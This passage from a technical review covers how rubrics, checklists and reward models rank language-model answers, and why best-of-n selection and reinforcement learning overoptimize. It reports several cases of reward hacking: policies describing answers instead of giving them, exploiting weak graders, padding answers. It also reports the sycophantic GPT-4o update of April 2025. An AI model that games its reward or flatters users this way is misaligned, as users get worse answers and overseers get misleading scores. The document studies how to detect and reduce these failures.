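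For paper citations, the ratio was 4.4 to 1 in the trained model's favour. Those papers had no natural groups of rivals, so the researchers compared every highly cited paper with every other paper. The ratio therefore repeats the difference in AUC and is not separate evidence about selection. The trained model did better in 13 of the 16 tasks that allowed some version of the test, although several of these had very few groups. The critics tied in two, including choosing which software changes to accept. The rubrics did better at predicting the crowd's favourite cartoon captions, where neither critic could see the cartoon.

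All these texts came from many different people. In an experiment much closer to best-of-n, the researchers sampled 16 answers per prompt from one language model and found no detectable difference between the rubrics' choices and the trained model's. About a third of the criteria gave every candidate the same verdict. The scores of two separately trained models had a correlation of 0.89 across prompts but only 0.21 within a group of 16. The researchers concluded that all the critics were mostly ranking noise. A critic that has learned to recognize popular stories may therefore be little help in choosing among samples from one language model unless it was trained on similar ones.

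The critics' preferences did differ when the pool was more varied. It included stories by people and stories generated with three families of language model and six sets of instructions. The rubrics favoured rising tension, payoff and dialogue, while the trained model favoured rhythm, subtext and a distinctive voice. For a prompt about a necromancer, the rubrics chose a scene between a master and an apprentice that was half dialogue, and the trained model chose a first-person account with no dialogue. Each critic ranked the other's choice about tenth out of 22. No people judged these stories, so the experiment doesn't show which choice readers would prefer.

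### Checklists for individual requests

A fixed rubric applies the same criteria to every story, but many requests have their own requirements. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used a 72-billion-parameter model to write a separate checklist for each of 130,000 requests from real users. For "Translate to Spanish: Hello how are you doing?", the checklist covers whether the text is in Spanish and whether it is a complete and accurate translation.

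The researchers compared two ways of writing checklists. In the first, the large model was given only the request. In the second, it was also given answers of varying quality from four smaller models, and it listed the ways an answer could fail, with a weight from 0 to 100 for each item. The researchers examined checklists for 50 requests by hand and preferred the ones based on answers 56% of the time and the others 38%. The biggest improvement was that items more often tested only one thing.

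The large model scored each answer from 0 to 100 on every item 25 times, and the researchers averaged the scores for each item. If code could check an item exactly, such as whether the letter R appears at least three times, the model also wrote a program that returned 0 or 100, and the item's final score was the average of the program's score and the model's average score. The answer's total score was the weighted average of its item scores.

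In early experiments, policies learned to satisfy the checklists by describing an answer instead of giving one. The checklists had evidently left out something any reader would have taken for granted. The researchers fixed this by adding a requirement to every checklist, with the maximum weight, that the answer address the request directly and in a suitable tone.

The main experiment sampled two answers to each request from a policy with 7 billion parameters and kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one checklist item. It then trained the policy on these pairs with direct preference optimization, which makes the higher-scoring answer in each pair more likely relative to the other. For comparison, it trained the same starting policy on pairs that other critics had chosen.

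| Critic used for training | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Checklists | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |
| Skywork, a reward model with 27 billion parameters | 76.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| ArmoRM, a reward model with 8 billion parameters | 76.0 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 37.6 |
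| The same 72-billion-parameter judge without checklists | 75.2 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |

Only the checklists improved the policy on all five benchmarks. The last row is the best evidence that the checklists themselves helped, because the same judge model did worse without them on every benchmark. When it graded the Spanish translation without a checklist, it gave 100 both to a correct answer and to a jumble of several languages. With the checklist, it gave the correct answer 95 and the jumble 0.

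The paper's title overstates its results, however. IFEval, InFoBench and FollowBench test whether an answer obeys explicit instructions, which is what a checklist measures. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval measure how often a policy's answers beat a rival model's on more ordinary requests, and the Skywork reward model did better on both. Its lead was small on Arena-Hard but clear on AlpacaEval, at 44.8 to 36.2. Longer answers explain part of the AlpacaEval lead, which shrinks to 41.5 against 37.1 after adjusting for length.

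For ranking, the evidence favours reward models more strongly. On RewardBench, checklists picked the better answer in 71.4% of safety pairs and 88.5% of reasoning pairs, while the Skywork reward model scored 93.0% and 98.1%. On difficult chat pairs, the checklists scored 80.7%, better than ArmoRM's 76.8% but well below Skywork's 89.9%. These checklists came from the request alone, so the version based on sample answers might have done somewhat better.

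An example from Viswanathan and colleagues suggests why checklists can be weak rankers. A user asked for a sentence containing "dense", and two answers each gave a correct sentence about a forest. The checklist judge scored them 97.3 and 96.6, while the reward model Skywork scored them 33.1 and 8.0. When every candidate does what the user asked, a ranker has to choose by smaller differences in quality, which a checklist barely measures. Viswanathan and colleagues instead present the example as a sign that reward models are too sensitive, and they may be right about these two sentences.

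Checklists are also slow. Grading two answers to each request took 92 hours on eight powerful GPUs, or roughly ten seconds of GPU time per answer. The reward model that Chang and colleagues timed took about 0.04 seconds, though the hardware may have been different. Using 5 scores per item instead of 25 cut the grading time to 40 hours and kept most of the benefit, but results on FollowBench were less consistent.

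### Exploiting the grader and the rubric

When a policy trains on a rubric's score, it can exploit mistakes by the grader or omissions in the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues measured the two problems separately. They trained a policy with 7 billion parameters on medical and scientific questions, each with its own rubric. Some runs used a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and others used a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models graded the same answers but did not influence the training. On medical answers, the weak grader agreed with the panel on about 83% of criteria, and the strong grader agreed on about 92%.

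Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria for which an answer had newly gained credit. They counted a gain as wrong if all three panel models rejected it, and weighted each gain by the points its criterion was worth.

| Grader | Wrong gains in medicine | Wrong gains in science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

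Results were similar on HealthBench, which was not used in training. Under the weak grader, the medical policy's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and then fell to 0.277. Under the strong grader, it reached 0.319 by step 350 and stayed close to that.

The weak grader made about seven times as many of these mistakes, but both graders made the same kinds. They gave full credit to answers that met only part of a criterion, credited claims that an answer implied but did not state, or accepted a related point in place of the required one. A rubric writer can prevent some of these mistakes by splitting compound criteria into separate ones.

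The strong grader's error rates may be overestimated, because the panel makes mistakes too. When the researchers compared the models with medical and scientific experts, the strong grader matched them about as well as each panel member did. Requiring all three panel models to agree reduces the panel's errors but doesn't eliminate them.

Better grading did not improve the answers overall. In the medical training run with the strong grader, the panel models preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained policy's on 78.4% when they did not. The trained policy's answers were almost three times as long as the untrained policy's. On a seven-point scale, they scored 1.07 points higher for completeness but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

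The rubrics probably encouraged this. About 90% of their weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact or a safety warning, and less than 9% penalized errors or unwanted content. It is easier to list what an answer should mention than all the ways it could go wrong. HealthBench's rubrics give faults more weight, about 22%, and on its prompts the judges without rubrics found a smaller decline in overall quality, 0.24 points instead of 1.02. This is only a correlation, because the researchers did not train policies on rubrics with more penalties to see whether the decline would disappear.

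The instructions given to the judges without rubrics may have exaggerated the decline. These judges had to score conciseness separately, count false claims, and prefer a short, accurate answer to a long list with several errors. Patients or doctors might have been more tolerant of length, but no people compared the whole answers.

A ranker that uses such a rubric would also tend to choose the longest and most complete candidate, although best-of-n can only choose from what the policy already writes. A developer can add penalties for errors and padding, or have a judge who has not seen the rubric compare the winners with random candidates. If the judge does not prefer the winners, the rubric is probably missing something important.

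Another result suggests putting the rubric in the policy's prompt before sampling. The panel scored the untrained medical policy at 0.25, and training with the weak grader never raised its score above 0.38. With the rubric in its prompt, the untrained policy scored 0.75, partly because many criteria contain the answer. For example, one gives credit for stating that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy. Somebody has to know the right content already to write a criterion like that, so rubrics of this kind share a limitation with reference answers. Criteria about style or structure don't have this problem, and it is worth trying them in the policy's prompt before using a judge to apply them to 16 candidates.

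### Learning a rubric from preferences

Several methods combine the two approaches by extracting written criteria from people's choices. Spangher and colleagues compared three published ones, each with 2,000 labelled texts per task:

- **HypoGeniC** keeps up to 20 hypotheses about what makes a text succeed and replaces them as misclassified examples accumulate.
- **HypotheSAEs** breaks numerical representations of the texts into separate features, finds the features that best predict success and has a language model describe what the texts with each feature have in common.
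- **ExperiGen** has one model propose 30 hypotheses in each of four rounds and another test them on 300 labelled texts.

ExperiGen did best on most tasks. On stories, its criteria had an AUC of 0.689, better than the 0.665 of the researchers' own criteria but well below the trained model's 0.792.

A learned rubric can be short. The researchers also rebuilt a method by Weston and colleagues, in which a language model writes a rubric, tests it for failures and revises the instructions for writing the next one. In four minutes, this produced eight criteria for jokes with an AUC of 0.678, compared with 0.689 for the researchers' own 74 criteria and 0.747 for the trained model. Further revisions improved results on the 48 jokes used to make them but not on new jokes, so the first rubric was the best. A developer can avoid this by setting some labelled texts aside and stopping when results on those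 no longer improve.

Unlike ordinary rubrics, learned rubrics need preference data. But a developer can still read the criteria and delete any that reward something undesirable, such as fashionable wording. Similar methods can describe what a reward model has learned by using its scores in place of human labels.

Rubric scores can also serve as extra input to a trained model. Spangher and colleagues found that adding them made almost no difference where the model was already strong. The scores helped most in predicting which papers a conference would select for special presentation, a task where the model was weak. There they raised the AUC from 0.594 to 0.639. For a ranker with plenty of good comparisons, a rubric is therefore more useful for explaining and checking the rankings than for making them more accurate.

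Mahmoud and colleagues suggest updating rubrics during training, which other researchers have done by comparing pairs of answers. These comparisons can reveal new faults that the policy develops, such as padding, which a rubric written before training could easily miss. A new criterion can then penalize them.

### Which critic to use

Many targets have several parts, and a developer can use a different critic for each. For a wedding speech of under 500 words that mentions the couple's dog, a program can check the length and a checklist can check for the dog. A reward model can then choose among the speeches that pass. This order saves computation, because the critics that need more of it score fewer candidates.

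| Critic | Suitable target | Cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical metric | Tasks with little freedom in wording, such as translation | Almost no compute, but a trusted reference for every prompt | Ranks a good paraphrase below a false statement that reuses the reference's words |
| Program | Properties with a definite answer, such as length or passing a test | Almost no compute once someone has written it | Passes a bad answer that obeys the rule |
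| Checklist for each request | Requests with several explicit requirements | No preference data, but a judge model has to grade every item for every candidate | Barely separates candidates that all do what the user asked |
| Rubric by experts | Standards that experts can state, such as a safety policy | Experts' time and a judgement on every criterion | Rewards long answers that mention everything and misses faults that nobody listed |
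| Learned rubric | Tastes that a developer wants to inspect, with a few thousand labels available | Labels, a search for criteria and a judgement on each one | Leaves out the part of people's taste that the search failed to name |
| Reward model with a single score | Shared tastes that people can't fully state | Many human comparisons, then one quick reading per candidate | Gives no reasons and learns raters' shortcuts, such as favouring length |
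| Generative reward model | Answers that a judge can check by reasoning, or a close choice between a few finalists | Training data and a written analysis for every comparison | Changes its verdict with the order of the answers, or gives reasons that don't explain the verdict |

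## When a higher score stops meaning a better answer

A reward model's score is partly true quality and partly error, and best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of n candidates, selects for both. The chosen candidate is usually better than average, but its score is usually also too high, and this error grows with n.

In the earlier example with normal distributions, the critic's score had a correlation of 0.5 with quality. Such a score behaves like true quality plus an independent error with three times the variance, so on average three quarters of any lead in score is error. The best of 4 candidates is 0.51 standard deviations better than average, but its score overstates that lead by 1.54. For the best of 64, the figures are 1.17 and 3.52. The overstatement grows with the number of candidates, but the chosen answer still improves. Quality falls only if the errors are worse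 among the top-scoring answers than elsewhere.

Suppose one answer in 200 is a warm, fluent reply that ignores the question. Its true quality is 2 standard deviations below average, but the critic scores it above every ordinary answer. The critic scores all other answers as before.

| n | Chance that the candidates include an overrated reply | Average quality of the winner if they don't | Average quality of the winner overall |
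|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2% | 0.51 | 0.46 |
| 16 | 8% | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| 64 | 27% | 1.17 | 0.30 |
| 256 | 72% | 1.41 | −1.05 |

When the ranker picks the highest-scoring answer from a set of candidates, the quality of its picks peaks at about 16 candidates. At 256, it does much worse than picking at random, even though the winning answer's score is higher than with smaller sets. A test of pairwise accuracy would hardly reveal the problem, because only 1% of random pairs contain an overrated answer.

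Researchers call it overoptimization or reward hacking when a higher score stops meaning a better answer. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Stiennon and colleagues saw quality fall this way when they optimized for ROUGE and for early reward models.

### Measuring the decline

Tracing the whole curve would require a great many human judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first systematic measurement by using a large reward model in place of people. They took this "gold" model, which had 6 billion parameters, from the InstructGPT project and treated its scores as true quality. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized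 a policy against each proxy and recorded how the gold score changed.

The gold score rose and then fell. For best-of-n, the curve that fitted best was

R(d) = d(α − βd)

and for reinforcement learning it was

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in gold score over the original policy, and d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the original one. The constant α describes how fast quality rises at first, and β describes how strongly further optimization counteracts that rise. Both constants depend on the method, the reward model and its training data. The second formula is unreliable close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

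The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, with a gain of 1. This corresponds to a KL divergence of 4, or about 150 candidates. At d = 3, which takes about 22,000 candidates, the gain drops to 0.75. Gao and colleagues chose the form of the curve from data with up to 1,000 candidates, and it then also fit a new experiment with up to 60,000.

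Larger proxies gave higher peaks, and β fell smoothly as their size increased. More data also helped once there were more than about 2,000 comparisons; below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as much data raised the gold score substantially, while making four passes through the same data did not raise it. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion because it started higher, but its quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

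Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a KL limit that is safe for one method is a poor guide to a safe limit for the other. The two methods looked more alike when compared at equal proxy scores. Reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between proxy and gold scores but eventually reached a higher gold score.

Gao and colleagues attribute the two constants to different kinds of error. Random noise in the proxy's scores makes selection less effective and so lowers α, as in the normal example, but it can't make quality fall. They attribute the fall, and so most of β, to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data, because the proxy's scores are no longer a good guide to the quality of such answers.

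The gold model had the same architecture as the proxies, and reward models tend to share mistakes, so a proxy may resemble the gold model more closely than it resembles human judgement. The experiment also leaves out cases where raters themselves choose an answer that only looks good. For both reasons, the actual quality of answers could start to decline earlier than it did in the experiment.

### How much optimization the data can support

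The same decline appeared in later experiments under more realistic conditions. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) reproduced it with openly available models, then mislabelled 25% of the training pairs to imitate disagreement between raters. *Regularized Best-of-N Sampling with Minimum Bayes Risk Objective for Language Model Alignment* (Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues, 2024) cites a study by Dubois and colleagues in which best-of-n answers got worse beyond 16 candidates with that much label noise. In Jinnai and colleagues' own tests, quality fell beyond 32 candidates when the reward model had little training data. Both numbers are well within the range developers use, whereas some of the declines Gao and colleagues measured appeared only with thousands of candidates.

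Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, the true quality of answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the gain from any method is at most

σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The second term reflects how little comparisons can reveal. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt, and a ranker can't do better than to find the best of these. The expected maximum of m normal values grows roughly as √(2 log m). Once K exceeds the second term, optimizing harder can't raise the limit, though the formula doesn't explain why quality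 would fall.

To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on M comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy, they found the n that gave the highest gold score, up to 8,192. With the smallest proxy, these peaks lay almost on a straight line when plotted against √(log M), with an R² of 0.992, where 1 is a perfect fit. The fit was much worse for √M (0.803) and M (0.571), but almost as good for log M (0.990). The experiment therefore gives strong evidence that data has sharply diminishing returns and weaker evidence for the exact formula. Going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only about 25%.

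The researchers enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, each with 300 comparisons, so the result could be due to more comparisons, more varied prompts, or both. A developer who retrains a reward model on much more data should look for the best n again, since it may have risen.

### When best-of-n is close to optimal

Huang and colleagues explain the decline without assuming normal distributions. They compare best-of-n with a better policy that the developer would like to match, and call the difference in average true quality the regret. With quality on a scale from 0 to 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, their upper limit on the regret is

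C/n + √(n × ε²)

Here ε² is the critic's mean squared error on ordinary answers from the original policy. The coverage coefficient, C, measures how rare the target's answers are under the original policy. It is the ratio of an answer's probability under the target to its probability under the original policy, averaged over the target's answers. If the target picks evenly from the best 1% of the original policy's answers, C is 100.

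The first term shrinks as n grows, because the candidates are more likely to include a good answer. The second grows because best-of-n can make an answer up to n times as likely, which can multiply the critic's average squared error by n. In the warm-reply example, the critic is badly wrong about one answer in 200. These errors add little to ε², but best-of-256 returns such a reply 72% of the time.

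The sum is smallest when n is roughly (C/ε)^(2/3), which gives a regret of about (Cε²)^(1/3). The lowest regret that any method could guarantee is about √(Cε²). If Cε² is 0.001, these regrets are 0.10 and 0.03, so best-of-n can have much higher regret than necessary, even with the best n.

Best-of-n with a well-chosen n reaches the lower figure if no answer is more than about C times as likely under the target as under the original policy. Picking evenly from the best 1% of answers meets this condition, as does picking evenly from all correct solutions to a mathematics problem. A target that favours a few excellent but extremely rare answers does not meet it. Best-of-n is therefore better justified for questions with right and wrong answers than for stories, where a rarer and better answer may always exist.

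Huang and colleagues also designed an algorithm that avoids the decline. It is pessimistic, meaning it limits how much a high score can count in case the score is wrong.

1. Sample n candidates and score them.
2. Find the threshold λ at which the average of max(0, (score − λ)/β) over the candidates equals 1. This β is a setting for the degree of caution and has nothing to do with the β in the curves of Gao and colleagues.
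3. Give each candidate the weight max(0, (score − λ)/β), so that those below the threshold get zero.
4. Go through the candidates in turn, accept each with a probability proportional to its weight, and return the first one accepted.

Suppose four candidates score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, and β is 0.2. The threshold is then about 0.37, and the weights are 0, 0.17, 1.17 and 2.67, which give the candidates a 0%, 4%, 29% and 67% chance of being selected. The highest-scoring candidate is therefore selected most often, but not always.

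The weights also prevent any answer from becoming more than about 1/β times as likely as under the original policy, however many candidates the developer samples. If β is 0.1, the warm reply from the example could rise from about 0.5% of the output to at most about 5%. Soft best-of-n gives weaker protection because its weights grow exponentially with the score.

In tests on school mathematics, the pessimistic algorithm helped most with a poor reward model. With 8,192 samples and the weakest of four reward models, best-of-n lowered the policy's accuracy by 5.6%, while the pessimistic algorithm raised it by 0.9%. With the two strongest reward models, best-of-n did slightly better. Over three sets of questions and four reward models, the pessimistic algorithm did better in eight of the twelve comparisons, often by less than the margin of error. The tests also favoured the pessimistic algorithm,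 because the researchers chose its best β for each case but fixed n at a very high value for best-of-n. All of these questions had right answers, so the tests don't cover the situation where the theory predicts the largest benefit.

Sriraman and Block propose a simpler method, which samples n candidates and returns one at random from the top 1/M of them. With n = 256 and M = 16, it chooses at random among the best 16. In the example, the warm reply would make up 8% of the output, and average quality would be about 0.75, compared with 0.66 for best-of-16 and −1.05 for best-of-256. Sriraman and Block proved that quality, measured by win rate, doesn't fall as n grows if M stays fixed. But M needs tuning just as n does, and they expect most developers to stay with ordinary best-of-n.

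### Mistakes at the top of the ranking

A critic can be wrong about mediocre answers without doing much harm, since best-of-n rarely returns them. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) calculated how much more the top-ranked answers matter in reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. If the critic ranks answers from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), the true quality of an answer at rank u counts in proportion to e^(u/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. With β = 0.1, a mistake about the top-ranked answer matters about 150 times as much as one about the median answer.

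In calculations with faulty critics, one that put the best 10% of answers in the right order and misjudged all the others still came close to the ideal win rate once optimization was moderately strong. A critic that reversed the order of the best answers looked fine under light optimization, but its win rate fell as optimization increased.

The formula also implies a limit to that fall. A critic that reverses the order of only the best 20% of answers will end up choosing answers at the true 80th percentile, which is disappointing but not disastrous. A collapse like the one in the table requires bad answers to get the highest scores. A developer therefore needs to know whether the critic can separate excellent answers from good ones and whether it gives any terrible answers a top score.

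Examples of excellent answers are hard to collect because the policy seldom writes them. *Chasing the Tail* takes them from stronger models. A reward model trained on these answers might learn to recognize the stronger models' style, so the paper uses them to refine rubrics instead. A language model compares two answers, describes what makes one better and adds this to the rubric. The researchers then trained an 8-billion-parameter policy on each version of the rubrics and measured how often its answers beat those of a stronger version of the same model. On general requests, the win rate was 31.3% with the initial rubrics, 33.5% after a comparison of two good answers and 36.8% after a comparison of two great ones. Four comparisons of great answers from a varied set of models raised it to 39.7%. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the results, so human judges might have found a smaller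 improvement. The equivalent for a reward model is to have raters compare the winners of several best-of-n runs with one another, as well as random samples.

### What overrated answers look like

In subjective tasks, the reward model usually overrates a feature that correlates with quality in ordinary answers. Length is the most familiar example. Gao and colleagues saw optimized policies write very long answers when short ones would have been better. They suggest that if longer answers are better throughout the training data, the reward model learns that longer is always better, and optimization then makes answers so long that this is no longer true. Policies trained on rubrics that mostly reward completeness have the same problem.

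Headings and bullet points make a comparison of phone contracts easier to read, but a reward model that has learned to favor them may also give a letter of condolence a higher score for having them. Confident answers are often well informed, but raters who don't check facts can't tell which ones are bluffs. A reward model trained on their ratings may then score a confident guess above a correct answer that admits some doubt.

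Flattery is harder to correct because raters may sincerely enjoy it. A user who shows a chat assistant a weak business plan may prefer the reply that calls it brilliant. A reward model that scores this reply higher predicts the user's preference correctly, even though the reply doesn't help the user.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In a well-known failure of this kind, OpenAI released an update on 24 and 25 April 2025 that made GPT-4o, then one of the main models in ChatGPT, markedly sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI responded by changing the model's standing instructions on 27 April. The next day it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

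OpenAI trains such models by reinforcement learning on a weighted mix of reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and changed how the model used fresh data and its memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user ratings probably made matters worse because they sometimes favour agreeable answers. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on the company's forum, quotes OpenAI's first explanation, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

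OpenAI's tests before release did not stop the update. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, but none of those it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and didn't name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI chose the favourable results over the testers' impressions and released the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

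The user trial was a poor check for this fault because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the new reward signal used. A model that had learned to win approval would therefore do well in the trial. A test can reveal overoptimization only if it measures something that the reward does not. OpenAI has since said that it will test for sycophancy before each release, let behavioural problems block a release even when the metrics are good, and give more weight to testers' impressions.

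The company's own account doesn't give the signal weights or test results, so outsiders can't tell how much the user ratings contributed. It also concerns training rather than ranking, although a best-of-n ranker built on the same ratings would have the same bias.

### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to reduce n, the number of candidates, which also saves computation. In the example, going from 256 candidates to 16 removes most of the damage, but it also gives up some real improvement on prompts where the critic is reliable. The right n depends on the critic, the policy and the prompt. The equivalent in reinforcement learning is to stop training early. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early and gave no better gold score for a given KL divergence, although they warn that this may depend on the training settings.

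**A penalty for unusual answers.** Answers that the critic badly overrates are often unlike the others. Jinnai and colleagues therefore add a bonus for similarity to the other candidates:

total = reward model score + β × average similarity to the candidates

A small language model turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and two answers are as similar as their lists. The ranker does ordinary best-of-n when β is zero and picks the most typical candidate when β is very large.

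The researchers tested the method on general instructions and on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness prompts, with up to 128 candidates and three fairly weak reward models. They scored the results with a stronger reward model, and the method beat ordinary best-of-n in most settings. Penalizing answers based on their probability under the policy mostly didn't help. Probability is a poor measure of how unusual an answer is, since "Yes I will do it" and "Yes I'll do it" count as different texts.

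The best β ranged from 0.05 to 20 depending on the reward model and the prompts, so β needs tuning for each new ranker. About ten test prompts were enough to get close to the best value. The number of similarities grows with the square of n, but each takes little computation. No people judged the answers. The method also suits creative work poorly because it prefers typical candidates. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) argues more generally that cautious methods can prevent a ranker from finding outstanding answers when the reward model is informative.

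Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data, varying the order of the examples and the random starting values of the output layer. They combined the five scores by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a multiple of the variance. Suppose all five models score answer A at about 2, while four score answer B at 1 and the fifth scores it at 7. B has the higher average, 2.2, but A wins under the other two rules.

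With 12,500 candidates, all three rules improved the final gold score by up to about 30% over a single reward model, and by up to about 75% when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. With those wrong labels, quality still eventually fell under the simple average, but not under the two cautious rules. The gain is likely to be much smaller with 16 candidates, because a single model has less opportunity to go wrong. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules also needed a small KL penalty to prevent the decline. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered quality.

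An ensemble of five reward models takes five times the computation to train and run, and it can't correct a mistake that all five make. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles reduced reward hacking without eliminating it, because the members had similar error patterns. Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately did better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning, but pretraining several models takes far more computation. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a mathematical reason why shared errors persist. As an ensemble grows, its independent errors cancel out, but the policy it produces approaches the one that suits the members' average score, including any bias they share, such as higher scores for long answers if most raters liked them.

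The variance between several reward models' scores is one estimate of how uncertain a score is, but researchers have looked for estimates that take less memory and computation. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) proposes a way to get one from a single reward model. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) trains a second model to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. When the prediction is poor, the answer is probably unlike those typical answers, so the ranker lowers the answer's score. On school mathematics, accuracy with this method kept rising as the number of candidate answers (n) grew, while accuracy with ordinary best-of-n rose and then fell.

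These methods detect unfamiliar answers, so they work poorly against faults that are common in the training data, such as flattery, which the reward model may score with full confidence. They also measure something different from the spread of scores that Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed. A reward model can be quite certain that people disagree about a poem, and a developer might not want to penalize the poem for that disagreement.

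**Fresh comparisons.** The developer can also have raters compare the answers that the optimized system now produces, retrain the reward model on their choices and repeat. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit for reinforcement learning. If k rounds each cover an equal part of the total distance d, the gain becomes

R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

so k rounds add βd log k to the gold score. This assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round and that the distances add up. It also implies that fresh data doesn't reduce the loss from random noise. In simulations with a gold reward model, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that overoptimization did shrink from round to round, but that the improvement levelled off after about three. Starting each round from the original policy was the most robust choice, although it limited how far the policy could improve.

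New human labels are slow and expensive to collect, but developers can learn much more about this problem by labeling selected answers than random ones. In the example, 1,000 random samples contain about five of the overrated replies, while 1,000 winners of best-of-256 contain about 720. Even a small batch of comparisons between winners and random samples would expose the fault if the raters can recognize it. If the raters also prefer the flattering answer, new comparisons reinforce the bias, and the developer has to change the instructions or the raters.

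## Testing a ranker before relying on it

A ranker's own scores can't show whether people would like the answers it picks, so a developer has to test it in other ways. It makes sense to start with the tests that take the fewest resources, because the developer can skip the rest if the ranker fails one. Measuring accuracy on comparisons that raters have already made takes only computation. Testing whether the ranker can find the best of several answers, and whether style or length skews its scores, requires some new test examples. Having people compare its choices with random candidates takes raters' time, and training a policy on its scores usually takes the most resources.

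### Accuracy on held-out pairs

The developer should set test comparisons aside before training and keep all the comparisons for one prompt on the same side of the split. Otherwise the ranker may have learned about the test answers during training. As in training, both answers in a pair should come from the policy that the ranker will be used with.

Pairwise accuracy means little until the developer compares it with the accuracy of always choosing the longer answer and with how often raters agree. Rater agreement limits how accurate any ranker can be. Suppose that raters preferred the longer answer in 60% of the pairs, and that the ranker is right about 85% of those pairs and 45% of the rest. Its overall accuracy is 69%, but it does worse than chance on the pairs where raters preferred the shorter answer.

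A judge that compares two answers should be tested on every pair in both orders. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested a reasoning judge with 7 billion parameters on a set of instruction-following comparisons. It was right 29.6% of the time with the answers in one fixed order and 75.8% with the order reversed. When the researchers shuffled the order at random, its accuracy was 51.0%, which could be mistaken for guessing but came largely from a preference for one position.

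*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* reports how often eight prompted judges chose the same position when its 263 pairs of creative texts were shown in both orders. The rate ranged from 10.6% for Kimi-K2.6 to 78.7% for GPT-4o-mini. A judge is right in only one of the two orders on such pairs, so its accuracy on them is exactly 50%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose the same position on 62% of pairs and averaged 58.4% accuracy overall, so it must have been right on about 72% of the rest. Kimi-K2.6 was far more consistent, but it was right on only 57% of the pairs where it chose the same text both times. Consistency therefore doesn't guarantee accuracy, and a developer can get useful verdicts from an inconsistent judge by ignoring those that change with the order.

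### Public benchmarks for taste

Those 263 pairs come from WritingPreferenceBench, which Ying, Li and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Beyond Correctness*. The full set has 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs. The prompts are detailed, such as one for a modern poem about a grandmother's broken refrigerator. Twenty language models wrote the texts, and the researchers removed any with serious grammatical or factual errors to test whether reward models can recognize good writing without relying on such errors.

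Two widely used reward models from the first Skywork series did about as well as guessing on the English pairs, averaging 53.1% and 46.8% where guessing would give 50%. Xu and colleagues repeat these figures in a 2026 comparison, in which the best prompted judge, Claude 4 Opus, scored 61.0%. But they included only three of the original study's 14 prompted judges and left out the best, Doubao-1.5-Pro, which scored 68.7%.

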